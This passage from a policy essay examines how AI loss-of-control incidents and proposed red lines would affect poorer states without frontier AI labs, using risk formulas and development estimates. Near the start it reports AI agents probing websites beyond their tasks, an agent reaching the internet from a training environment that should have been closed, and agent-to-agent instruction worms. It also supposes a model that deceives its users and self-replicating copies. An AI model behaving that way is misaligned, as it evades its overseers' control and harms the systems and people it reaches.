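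The agents in these logs were doing tasks unrelated to hacking. They were looking up statistics and pictures, and some started probing a website when it did not provide the material they were looking for. A country can therefore be exposed to this kind of probing just by having data that somebody on another continent wants, even if it isn't rich and doesn't use AI itself.

Hall (2026) draws a general lesson from the Australian case in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. The case is a better warning about detection than about damage. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that should have been closed. According to 北京商报, the company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in about three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models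 until 1 October, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI responded in less than 20 minutes, whereas the Australian government did not hear of the June breach for almost three months.

In September, 22 leaders endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories, who include the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, ask for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. Such reporting could matter as much as any prohibition to a state without a lab.

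### How the harm would travel

An incident more serious than these could harm a state without frontier labs in at least five ways, and the same state's protection against them may range from strong to almost none.

AI agents might break into the computer systems of banks, tax offices or hospitals and steal, alter or delete data. Low digitisation reduces a country's exposure, because nobody can hack a land registry that exists only on paper. Nigeria has less of this protection than its income suggests, since Nigerians make a very large number of instant bank transfers. The protection can also disappear quickly. In Myanmar, the share of people with internet access rose from less than 1 per cent in 2011 to about 44 per cent in 2020, according to *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024).

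Slow repairs increase the damage. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but because this share has hardly changed, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

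Finding a software flaw helps only those who install the fix. A bank in Oslo has staff who install fixes every week, while a provincial hospital in a poor country may have one technician and computers too old to receive updates. Once a supplier publishes a fix, anyone can study it to find the flaw, so those who have not installed it may be in more danger than before. AI agents that are good at finding flaws could therefore make rich countries safer while leaving poor ones more exposed.

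An AI system might run copies of itself on rented or hijacked computers. In this case, a lack of suitable hardware protects a country. If copies turned up in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, someone would have to decide which machines to switch off, and local companies might be using those machines. This would be harder for a government if a foreign company owned the data centre and refused to let government inspectors in.

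Malicious instructions could spread as well as copies of a whole model. In September, OpenAI published research on instructions that pass from one AI agent to another, much as a computer worm passes between machines. The experiments took place entirely in simulations, and 北京商报 reports that OpenAI saw no effects in the real world. But because a text instruction needs no data centre, it could reach any office whose AI agents read messages from other agents. A country's exposure would therefore depend on how many agents it uses, wherever the hardware is.

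**Failure of shared services.** AI agents could damage a cloud provider that thousands of organisations depend on, or engineers might have to take the provider offline to remove the agents. The outages of November 2026 illustrate this dependence. Within a week, faults hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The companies and the US government found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the faults, and nothing connects them to AI agents. But offices on every continent use Microsoft 365, and ministries in Accra and Oslo are equally unable to repair it.

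Rich countries have this kind of dependence too. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reports that Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement in November about relying too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. But Norway can afford a second supplier and backup systems. A poor country may have only one supplier, and it will not be that supplier's most important customer when engineers decide whom to reconnect first. Its civil servants may still know how to do the work on paper, though.

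Restrictions on AI can deepen this dependence. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that rules based on computing power make it harder for companies in the Global South to develop their own systems, which forces countries there to rely on software and infrastructure services from the Global North. They mainly criticize American export controls and similar rules. But if governments used such rules to enforce a red line, they could make a loss of control less likely while leaving latecomers more vulnerable to one.

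Suppose a frontier company discovers that a model it has released is deceiving its users, and switches it off everywhere within an hour. This might be the right decision, but a clinic in Kenya that relied on the model to read X-rays would lose it without anyone in Kenya having had a say.

The September pause did not have this effect because it covered internal research, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for other companies' software kept running. But if released models were shut down with the "kill switch" that Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados has demanded, Barbadians would lose access along with everyone else. The United States might also keep a withdrawn model running under close supervision for its own hospitals or armed forces while users abroad waited.

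Countries that use little AI would lose little. Those that use a lot could protect themselves by keeping staff who can work without it, or by running models that anyone can download, which no company can withdraw. But if the dangerous model is the downloaded one, nobody can switch it off from outside, and the country has to find and remove every copy itself.

**Financial contagion.** An incident can hurt a country without affecting its computers. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned the G20 about AI in 2026. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, explain in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that so many financial institutions rely on the same few AI models and cloud providers that one exploited weakness can spread rapidly.

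Banks that are less automated face a lower risk of direct damage, but that does not help a family whose son in London cannot send money home, or an exporter whose American buyer cannot pay. Investors also tend to move money out of poorer countries in a crisis, which makes it more expensive for their governments to borrow just when they need to. Norway's sovereign wealth fund would lose money too, but it would probably still be large enough to pay for repairs.

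### Who could detect and repair the damage?

A country's capacity to cope depends heavily on its income. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, the specialists who detect and contain cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six, according to *World Development Report 2026* figures cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Even if each of the six teams is in a different country, about three-quarters of the roughly 25 low-income countries have none by this count. Nigeria is in neither group because the World Bank classes it as lower-middle-income.

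Income is not the only factor, though. The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put 46 countries in the highest of its five tiers, including Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, none of which is rich. The index mostly measures commitments such as laws, strategies, training and official bodies, so a high score is weak evidence of how quickly a particular hospital installs a repair. Being in the top tier also did not get Australia's government an early warning in June.

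Knowledge of AI is scarcer than knowledge of cybersecurity. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten members when governments founded it in November 2024. Nine were high-income countries or the European Union, and the tenth was Kenya. India announced its own institute two months later. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. These governments have to rely on a model's developer to tell them what the model can do and whether an incident is over.

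Even a well-staffed team would need information that only the lab has, such as what the agent was trying to do, which other systems it visited and whether it left anything behind. The last question matters in Australia, where investigators are examining an internal government server that an agent wrote files to, according to YAC News. An American agency can pressure OpenAI through Congress, regulators and the courts. Australia at least got an apology and a promise to do better, but Thailand or Malawi would have less leverage.

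The frontier powers may also share information with each other before anyone else. Condon reports that the United States and China agreed in September to exchange information on AI dangers. The agreement could help everyone if it stops incidents early, but it covers the two countries that least need outside warnings.

### Are poorer countries especially vulnerable?

Abungu and colleagues make the fullest case that advanced AI especially endangers poorer countries. They wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Canadian think tank that also published the "Hyperpower" scenario, and several of them work with ILINA, an AI safety research programme. They expect highly capable AI, meaning systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable mental work, to affect the whole world, but to have a disproportionate effect on Global South countries with long-standing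 weaknesses.

Most of their argument is about AI that does what its owners want. In the section on jobs, they note that many poorer countries compete through cheap labour. If AI can do the work of a call centre, a British company has less reason to pay for one in India or Kenya, and robots might later reduce the demand for factory workers in the same way. The gains would go mainly to the countries that develop the technology.

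A similar argument applies to armed conflict. Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most wars involving states over the past 40 years. Better autonomous weapons would make wars there deadlier, and local armies would not have to invent them, because foreign powers already supply drones to the factions they support. Abungu and colleagues argue that recent histories of dictatorship, weak courts and missing data protection laws would leave citizens with little defence against a government that used AI to watch them. They also worry that models trained mostly on Western material will push other cultures aside.

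All of this could happen even if humans never lost control of an AI system. A red line against self-replicating AI would not help a call-centre worker in Nairobi who had lost their job, or a journalist police were tracking with facial recognition. Gupta and Reddie likewise think the immediate dangers for people in the Global South come from surveillance tools and specialised weapons, which rules aimed at the largest models do not cover.

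The part about misalignment is much shorter. After describing the general danger, Abungu and colleagues add that mass deaths in Global South countries are particularly unjust when caused by technology that mainly benefits the Global North. This argument about fairness does not establish that a misaligned system would be more likely to reach Kenya than Canada, or would do more damage there. The claim that these countries would be harmed "disproportionately" therefore has good support for jobs, war and repression, but little for loss of control.

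Parts of the other arguments still apply here, and the most useful concerns weak oversight. As of December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They doubted this would change soon, because regulators lack money and expertise and have more urgent work. A government that cannot investigate an AI system its own police bought could hardly track one that nobody controls. Weak oversight therefore lowers coping capacity in the risk formula.

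Abungu and colleagues' argument about manipulation also applies to loss of control, since they point out that an AI system may manipulate people without anyone intending it to. Surveys find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer countries, and Abungu and colleagues expect lower levels of education to make people easier to deceive. An uncontrolled system that needed human helpers might find them more easily where trust is higher or education lower. This evidence is indirect, though, because people who tell a survey that AI is trustworthy may be thinking of a translation app, and may still be suspicious when a stranger's chatbot asks for a bank password.

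An automated weapon that misreads its surroundings could also set off a rapid series of attacks and counterattacks without a commander's order. Countries already at war are the most likely to be using such weapons and the least able to stop and investigate.

Tombe (2026) claims more broadly in *Priorities for Africa* that Africa faces greater exposure to the harms of AI while having limited infrastructure and influence. Limited infrastructure makes recovery slower, but it also gives an AI agent less to break into. For loss of control, it would be more accurate to say that many African countries have low exposure, high vulnerability and low coping capacity. Which of these matters most depends on the incident.

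### Three states and two incidents

Three hypothetical latecomers illustrate how much depends on the incident. The first is a small island with 300,000 people, modern digital services and an economy based on tourism and banking. Nearly everything runs on one foreign cloud provider, and the government employs four cybersecurity specialists. The second is a low-income state with 100 million people, most of whom farm or trade in cash, though its capital has banks, mobile payments and a digital tax system. The third is a rich middle power with advanced industry, several suppliers for every important service and large teams of experts.

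In the first incident, AI agents escape from a company's test and break into payment systems and government databases around the world. Removing them takes a month. In the second, the company finds that its most popular model has been deceiving users and withdraws it everywhere for a month.

Both incidents in the example have already happened, so we can leave their probability out of the formula. The loss, as a share of one month's national output, is *E × V × (1 − C)*. All the numbers are invented, and they exclude financial contagion for now.

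| State | Incident | Exposure (*E*) | Vulnerability (*V*) | Coping capacity (*C*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitised island | Break-ins | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Large low-income state | Break-ins | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Rich middle power | Break-ins | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.2% |
| Digitised island | Withdrawal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Large low-income state | Withdrawal | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.8% |
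| Rich middle power | Withdrawal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8.4% |

The island does worst in both cases because it is nearly as digital as the rich state but has nobody to call for help. The break-ins hurt the low-income state slightly more than the rich one, despite its much lower exposure, because it can undo so little of the damage. The withdrawal hurts the rich state more and hardly affects the low-income state, where few people used the model.

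A frontier power would probably resemble the rich middle power, except that it would hear from the lab first and could order the lab's engineers to help. If this raised its coping capacity against break-ins to 0.9, it would lose 3.6 per cent, less than any of the three states without frontier labs. In the withdrawal scenario, the low-income state would still almost certainly lose less than the frontier power, because the frontier power's own companies would have built the model into everything they do.

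Contagion makes the low-income state's position worse. Suppose money from relatives abroad makes up 10 per cent of its income, and half of this fails to arrive during the month of break-ins. The state's loss then rises from 9 to about 14 per cent. This extra loss does not depend on how digital the country is.

The low-income state is safe now largely because it lacks things that its government is trying hard to provide, so development would change its position more than anything else. If it put most of its payments and public services online without hiring more specialists, its exposure to break-ins might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Its loss would then be 27 per cent even without contagion, about the same as the island's.

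The island could halve its loss from break-ins by raising its coping capacity from 0.3 to 0.65. Prompt warnings from the lab, a response team shared with its neighbours and a second supplier might achieve part of that increase. A red line that halved the chance of a break-in would reduce the island's expected loss by the same amount. The island would therefore benefit from preventing limited incidents, but it could also reduce its losses from them without requiring the frontier powers to stop anything.

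## How much development would a state without a frontier lab give up under a red line?

If the frontier powers stopped building more capable AI, people elsewhere would be safer from a loss of control, but they might also miss benefits that AI could have brought them. In a poor country, those could include a correct diagnosis or a child's only good mathematics lessons. Before supporting a red line, a government there has good reason to ask how much of this its people would lose.

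### Where experts are scarce

A clinic in rural Nigeria might have one nurse and no doctor. To supply a doctor, the government would have to teach a girl to read, keep her in school, pay for her medical training and then persuade her not to move to Lagos or London. This takes more than twenty years, and the country needs many thousands of doctors. An AI system that helps the nurse interpret a scan could arrive this year.

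The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) extends this argument to the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. These countries are also short of farm advisers, teachers and skilled officials, and training enough of them could take generations. AI could spread expert knowledge much sooner, so the World Bank thinks it could do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century".

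Coming late to AI could also leave a country much poorer than others. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. In the foreword, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity" and to make sure not to miss another technological revolution.

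Results from clinics, schools and farms support this argument. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper on Sub-Saharan Africa, cites a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in Kenya, in which AI support cut diagnostic errors by 16 per cent and treatment errors by 13 per cent. In Nigerian secondary schools, six weeks of tutoring by chatbot improved learning by about as much as two years of ordinary schooling. Farmers who received AI advice by text message had 16.6 per cent higher yields and 23 per cent higher farm incomes than a matched group who did not, though keener farmers may have been more likely to sign up. The World Bank describes a tutoring system in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones and taught nearly a year of mathematics for about $5 a student.

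Other projects have gone badly. A medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. In Kenya, a chatbot for small businesses helped those that were already doing well and hurt the weaker ones, whose owners more often followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses. Only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care. AI can do a lot of good in particular places, but nobody has yet shown that it speeds up a whole country's development.

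All the successes came from models that already exist, some of them small enough to run offline on a phone. These successes are strong evidence against taking such models away from people, but much weaker evidence of what a poor country would lose if nobody trained a more powerful one.

### From clinics to whole economies

Schindler and colleagues estimate AI's effect on an economy by multiplying three quantities in each sector, then adding up the sectors according to their size:

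*Productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of workers or firms using it × saving on each task*

Under current conditions, AI would raise productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa by only an estimated 0.2 per cent after ten years, compared with about 1 per cent in Europe. Extra investment would bring the total gain in output to 0.4 per cent. The gains are small because about four-fifths of the region's jobs involve little that today's AI can do, and fewer than 10 per cent of people use it.

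The IMF's more optimistic figure of 4 per cent comes from changing the assumptions. If Africans took up AI much faster, productivity would rise by a further 0.8 percentage points. Effective use in farming would add another 0.8, and use in other sectors that AI now barely affects would add 0.3. Together with the baseline gain, this makes 2.1 per cent. The remaining 1.9 points come from investment, which Schindler and colleagues assume will grow in proportion to productivity.

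Nearly half of the 4 per cent is therefore investment that the region would still have to attract. Schindler and colleagues stress that the scenario depends on governments providing better electricity, internet access and training. They also cite a separate analysis which found that side effects, such as workers and capital having to move between sectors, might reduce growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would cancel about a quarter of the gain.

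Four per cent in a decade is far less than a century of progress. In a country where income per person grows by 2 per cent a year, it equals two years of growth, while a century of growth at that rate would make people seven times as rich. The World Bank's phrase describes how quickly expert help could spread and is not based on an economic model. Even in the Bank's most optimistic growth estimate, AI raises the potential growth rate of developing economies in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year, which would make their economies about 8 per cent larger after ten years than they would otherwise be.

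Output may be the wrong measure, though. If a nurse with a $5 tool recognises a child's pneumonia in time, the child's survival adds almost nothing to that year's output. A government could reasonably care more about saving such children than about the 4 per cent.

Rich countries will probably gain more from AI than poor ones. The World Bank applied a similar method to 52 countries and found that productivity gains in advanced economies would be more than double those in developing ones. Lower use of AI in developing economies accounts for two-thirds of the difference, and the kinds of work people do account for the rest. In an IMF model that Schindler and colleagues cite, advanced economies also gain more than twice as much, unless poorer countries become much better prepared.

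By these estimates, Norway could lose a larger share of its output than Nigeria if AI stops improving. Norway is among the 20 countries where internet users are most likely to use ChatGPT, and its companies could start using a better model within weeks.

### Three kinds of loss

A government worried about losing "access" to AI might mean several things. A Kenyan clinic could lose the model its nurses use today. It could keep that model but wait until 2036 for a better one that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Or a company in Nairobi might never be allowed to train a rival to the American and Chinese models.

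The size of each loss depends on the rule. A narrow rule would ban specific dangerous behaviour, such as self-replication, while a broad one would stop everyone from training models more capable than today's best.

| Loss | Narrow prohibition | Broad halt |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models | None, unless a model in use breaks the rule | None, if existing models stay in service |
| Better models arrive later | A short delay for testing | A delay as long as the halt, possibly permanent |
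| Chance to build one's own | Extra costs for safety and testing | No chance of passing today's frontier |

Even a narrow prohibition, such as a ban on self-replication, would in effect halt AI development if inspectors insisted on proof of safety that developers probably cannot give. If inspectors accepted a good set of tests instead, a Kenyan clinic might get a new model a few months later and not notice the delay.

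Models that anyone can download are a harder case, because their developer cannot switch off every copy. If negotiators decided that this broke the Global Call's "termination principle", new downloadable models, which programmers in poorer countries adapt to local languages and laws, would disappear. The share of notable new models that are open has already fallen steadily since 2020, according to the World Bank.

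Enforcing a broad halt could also reduce access to today's models. Some of the proposals described earlier rely on controlling the supply of AI chips. The chips that train a new model can also run an old one for millions of schoolchildren, so a country that could not buy enough of them would have less AI even if every existing model remained legal. A fair halt would need to guarantee that poor countries could get chips to run permitted models, or use somebody else's cheaply.

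Most states without a frontier lab would lose little development in the near future by giving up the chance to build a frontier model. The World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual output. The Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local needs before trying to advance the frontier. Of about 3,600 AI start-ups in low- and middle-income countries, 84 per cent adapt existing technology for businesses or consumers, and fewer than 1 per cent do work such as building foundation models.

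India and the United Arab Emirates have more to lose, because companies or institutes there already train models from scratch. Even so, under a ceiling at today's frontier they could catch up with the leaders, provided that the rule set the same limit for everyone and did not cut off their supply of chips. A permanent ceiling would be a larger sacrifice, especially for Nigeria, which cannot build a frontier model now but might want to in 2050.

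### Would falling prices make up for a halt?

Poor countries seldom use the newest and most expensive models, so the price of older abilities may matter more to them than progress at the frontier. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

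Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from the study. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could correctly answer 75 per cent of the questions on a test of PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well at 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, but even a 5-fold yearly fall would bring the cost of a $1 task below one cent within three years.

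Poor users therefore get frontier abilities fairly soon after rich ones. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Suppose a school system in Ghana can only afford AI that was at the frontier two years ago. If the frontier stopped moving today, the schools could keep getting better AI for two more years before the halt affected them.

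This only works if prices keep falling during the halt, and they might not. OpenAI matched o3's test performance at a price hundreds of times lower by training a new model, not by making o3 cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing power, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the trend. A ban on all large training runs could therefore stop most of the fall in prices, while a ban on exceeding today's abilities would let companies keep making cheaper models that match them.

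A government in a poor country should therefore prefer a limit on what models can do over a limit on training itself. The people enforcing a halt may want the opposite, because research that makes a safe model cheaper can also make a forbidden one cheaper. A halt that permits such research may become harder to police each year. The proposed superintelligence treaty would restrict some research for this kind of reason.

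### What a better model cannot supply

Cheap AI is of little use to a school without electricity. About half the people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable power. About 35 million gain access each year, but the number without it falls by only about 5 million because the population is growing. In 2024, 38 per cent of Africans used the internet, compared with 68 per cent of people worldwide. The World Bank reports that 89 per cent of ten-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text, which makes it hard for them to learn from a chatbot.

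An example with invented numbers shows how these obstacles limit the savings from cheaper models. Suppose an AI-assisted consultation costs $2 for the model and $3 for power, an internet connection and the nurse's extra time. If the model's price fell 13-fold a year, Roodman's rate, it would be about a cent after two years, but the consultation would still cost about $3. Making the model free would then save almost nothing, so further savings would have to come from the other costs, such as the internet connection.

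The governments concerned have little money to fix this. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports on a World Bank study that found the poorest countries are entering the AI boom with heavy debts, weak investment and little capacity to build the infrastructure they need.

Based on the IMF's scenario, a rough guess is that a broad halt lasting ten years would leave Sub-Saharan Africa with about 3.4 per cent of extra output instead of 4, as long as existing models stayed available and affordable. Faster adoption mainly requires electricity, connections and skills, and the farming gains could come from tools like the text-message service, which already works. AI's spread into other sectors that it now barely affects is the part of the gain most likely to need better models. It contributes 0.3 of the 2.1 points of productivity, or about 0.6 of the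 4 per cent once a proportional share of the investment is added.

In the World Bank's scenarios for 2035, too, adoption matters more than technical progress. Rapid technical progress would raise the share of jobs that AI can affect in low- and middle-income countries about fourfold, whereas rapid adoption would raise the share of people using AI nearly twentyfold, and output depends on the two multiplied together. The Bank thinks adoption that fast is unlikely, but even in its baseline, use grows more than tenfold.

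But the gains from wider adoption depend partly on better models. A model that works well in spoken Hausa could help a farmer who cannot read, and one designed to gather more information before giving advice might have helped the struggling Kenyan businesses instead of hurting them. A halt would therefore also prevent some of the gains attributed above to adoption.

The larger gap in the calculation is that Schindler and colleagues' 4 per cent leaves out faster scientific research, which they mention could raise growth permanently. If a future model would have designed a much better malaria vaccine, Nigeria could lose far more from a halt than 0.6 per cent of its output, and most of the victims would be small children. Nobody knows how likely this is, or how much of it existing models could achieve. It is the best reason for a poor country to care about the frontier itself, but people who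 argue for access usually talk about chatbots and weather forecasts and hardly mention it.

### Could faster progress make some countries poorer?

More capable AI could hurt latecomers as well as benefit them. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse much of what developing countries have gained over the past half century by joining the world economy.

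The main danger is that cheap labour stops being an advantage once AI does the work for less, as Abungu and colleagues describe for call centres. Technologies that save raw materials could do similar damage to countries that export those materials. A few companies tend to dominate digital markets, so much of the profit would go to the rich countries where their owners live.

A country cannot escape this by refusing to use AI, because the harm comes from its customers using AI. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from call centres and office work for foreign companies. It loses $4 billion of these sales when the companies switch to AI, but gains $2 billion by using AI to improve farming and health care at home. It is $2 billion worse off even though it uses AI well, and it would be $4 billion worse off if it did not use AI at all.

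There are early signs of this in South Asia, where the World Bank finds that generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Such jobs are few but important to growth. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

For developing countries as a whole, the evidence is more encouraging. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of their jobs at risk of automation and could make 16.2 per cent substantially more productive, compared with 14.2 and 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. Schindler and colleagues are less optimistic about Sub-Saharan Africa, where they put about 13 per cent of jobs at significant risk of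 replacement and expect almost 10 per cent to benefit. Studies disagree on whether AI increases or reduces the work that rich countries send abroad.

These findings mostly concern AI that writes and talks. Poor countries are fairly safe from it because so many of their people farm, build and sew, but more capable AI could remove that protection. The World Bank estimates that if robots could do routine manual work, AI would affect more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035, compared with about a quarter if progress is moderate. Those figures include jobs people would do better with AI as well as jobs they would lose. Still, the next ten years of AI progress are a bigger threat to garment workers than today's chatbots are.

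If Korinek and Stiglitz are right, a broad halt would benefit a garment worker even if there were no danger of losing control of AI. A narrow ban on AI that copies itself or resists being switched off would not help her, because a robot can sew shirts without doing either. Neither rule would bring back the office jobs that existing models can already do.

Latecomers would therefore disagree about a halt on economic grounds alone. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have built up service exports and have many unemployed graduates, so they might save more jobs than they lost if progress slowed. Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand are among the largest developing-country exporters of the goods that go into AI systems, and their factories would lose orders under a halt.

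## Can a poor state rationally accept more of this risk than a rich one?

Suppose the governments of Norway and Nigeria read the same evidence about global loss of control of AI. Norway's government wants a halt to frontier AI, while Nigeria's accepts the danger for the sake of development. Nigeria's government might be mistaken, or it might be reasoning correctly from different circumstances. It could have four reasons for giving the danger less weight, and some are much better than others.

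Being poor gives a state no reason to think a catastrophe less likely, because the probability of a global loss of control does not depend on any one country's income. Nigeria and Norway should arrive at similar estimates if they have the same evidence. Nigerian officials may reasonably distrust experts who have worked for AI companies, but those experts could have motives to understate the danger as well as to exaggerate it.

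The government might instead expect its people to lose less. This is often true of limited incidents, as with the low-income country where few people used the withdrawn model. Extinction would kill everyone, but a government might still think its people had less to lose because they were poorer or had fewer years left to live.

A poor state might value the competing gain more than a rich one would. An extra $400 a year could pay for medicine and school fees for someone who lives on $4,000, while someone who lives on $40,000 might hardly notice it. This is a good reason to accept more risk if the money arrives.

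Finally, the government might give a harm less weight only because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. This is easy to confuse with urgency. A mother who buys malaria medicine instead of saving for her old age need not be impatient, because the medicine may do more good. People may discount the future in their own lives, but it is harder to justify when a government does it to citizens not yet born. It also makes little difference over short periods. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a harm three years away keeps 86 per cent of its weight, and one 25 years away keeps about 30 per cent.

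### What a year of life is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for AI that makes them richer. He starts from the value Americans put on their own lives. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they value a life at $10 million, because 10,000 of them would together receive that much for one expected death. Jones applies this typical figure to a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, a ratio he calls *v*.

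Jones also assigns death a welfare of zero and needs an assumption about how much welfare extra consumption adds. With logarithmic utility, equal percentage gains add equal welfare, so going from $4,000 to $8,000 a year is as good as going from $40,000 to $80,000.

Jones imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, Americans should run the system for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should never switch it on. He made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

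A simpler version, which follows from the same assumptions, is enough to compare two countries. Suppose a single decision multiplies everyone's consumption permanently by *g* and adds a probability *p* that everyone dies. If people refuse, their welfare is *v*. If they accept, it is *v* + ln *g*, but only if they survive. The two choices are equally good when

*(1 − p) × (v + ln g) = v*

which gives

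*p = ln g ÷ (v + ln g)*

This *p* is the break-even risk, the added probability of catastrophe that cancels the gain. People should accept the gain only if the decision adds less risk than this.

*v* is 6 for a rich state. Under logarithmic utility, a state with a tenth of the income has a *v* that is lower by ln 10 (about 2.3), which makes it about 3.7.

| Permanent gain in consumption | Break-even risk, rich state | Break-even risk, state with a tenth of the income |
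|---|---|---|
| 4% (the IMF's optimistic scenario for Sub-Saharan Africa) | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| 100% (consumption doubles) | 10.4% | 15.8% |

In this illustration, the poorer state can accept about one and a half times as much risk. A 4 per cent gain adds the same welfare in both countries, so the whole difference comes from the slightly uncomfortable assumption that poorer people have less to lose.

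People who defend a poor country's right to take risks are usually thinking of the size of the gain, and their argument is much stronger if rich and poor countries gain the same amount in dollars per person. An extra $400 a year is a 10 per cent rise for someone on $4,000 and a 1 per cent rise for someone on $40,000. The break-even risks are then 2.5 per cent and 0.17 per cent, so the poorer state can accept fifteen times as much risk.

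The benefits of AI seem unlikely to be distributed like that. If consumption rose in line with the IMF's baseline figures, 1 per cent for Europe and 0.2 per cent for Sub-Saharan Africa, the break-even risk would be 0.17 per cent for the rich state and 0.05 per cent for the poor one. The poor state should then accept less risk than the rich one, because it has less to gain.

A broad halt would also make the poor state lose only the part of the 4 per cent that depends on better models, which is about 0.6 points by the earlier rough guess. The break-even risk for that part is about 0.15 per cent, so if a halt reduced the chance of extinction by more than that, even the poor state would be better off with it.

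### Where the model breaks down

Logarithmic utility is only one assumption about how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit no matter how much people consume, so risking extinction to get richer becomes much less attractive. In Jones's example with a 1 per cent annual risk, raising relative risk aversion from 1 to 2 cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 40 years to four and a half, and the accepted chance of extinction from a third to 4 per cent.

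Higher risk aversion therefore makes Americans more cautious, but it has the opposite effect on poor people. With a value of 2, and *v* still 6 for the average American, the formula becomes

*v = 7c − 1*

where *c* is a person's consumption as a fraction of the American average. At a tenth of that average, *v* is −0.3. Life there has a negative value, which would mean that people were better off dead and should welcome extinction even if they got nothing for it.

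The value of life reaches zero at one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The results are nearly as strange just above that level. A country at a fifth of American consumption should accept a risk of 8.8 per cent for a 4 per cent gain and a risk of 56 per cent for a doubling, compared with 0.64 and 7.7 per cent for the United States.

Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year. They look both ways before crossing the road and walk for hours to take a sick child to a clinic, so they do not regard their lives as worthless. The formula is wrong for them because it was fitted to the average American.

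One fix is to measure *v* separately in each country. If people in both countries value a year of life at six years of their own consumption, their break-even risks for a given percentage gain are the same. The poor state's extra tolerance in the table therefore comes from the assumption about how the value of life changes with income. Jones does expect people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, to be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. That seems plausible, but his model doesn't reliably show how much more willing they would be.

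### How large is the danger?

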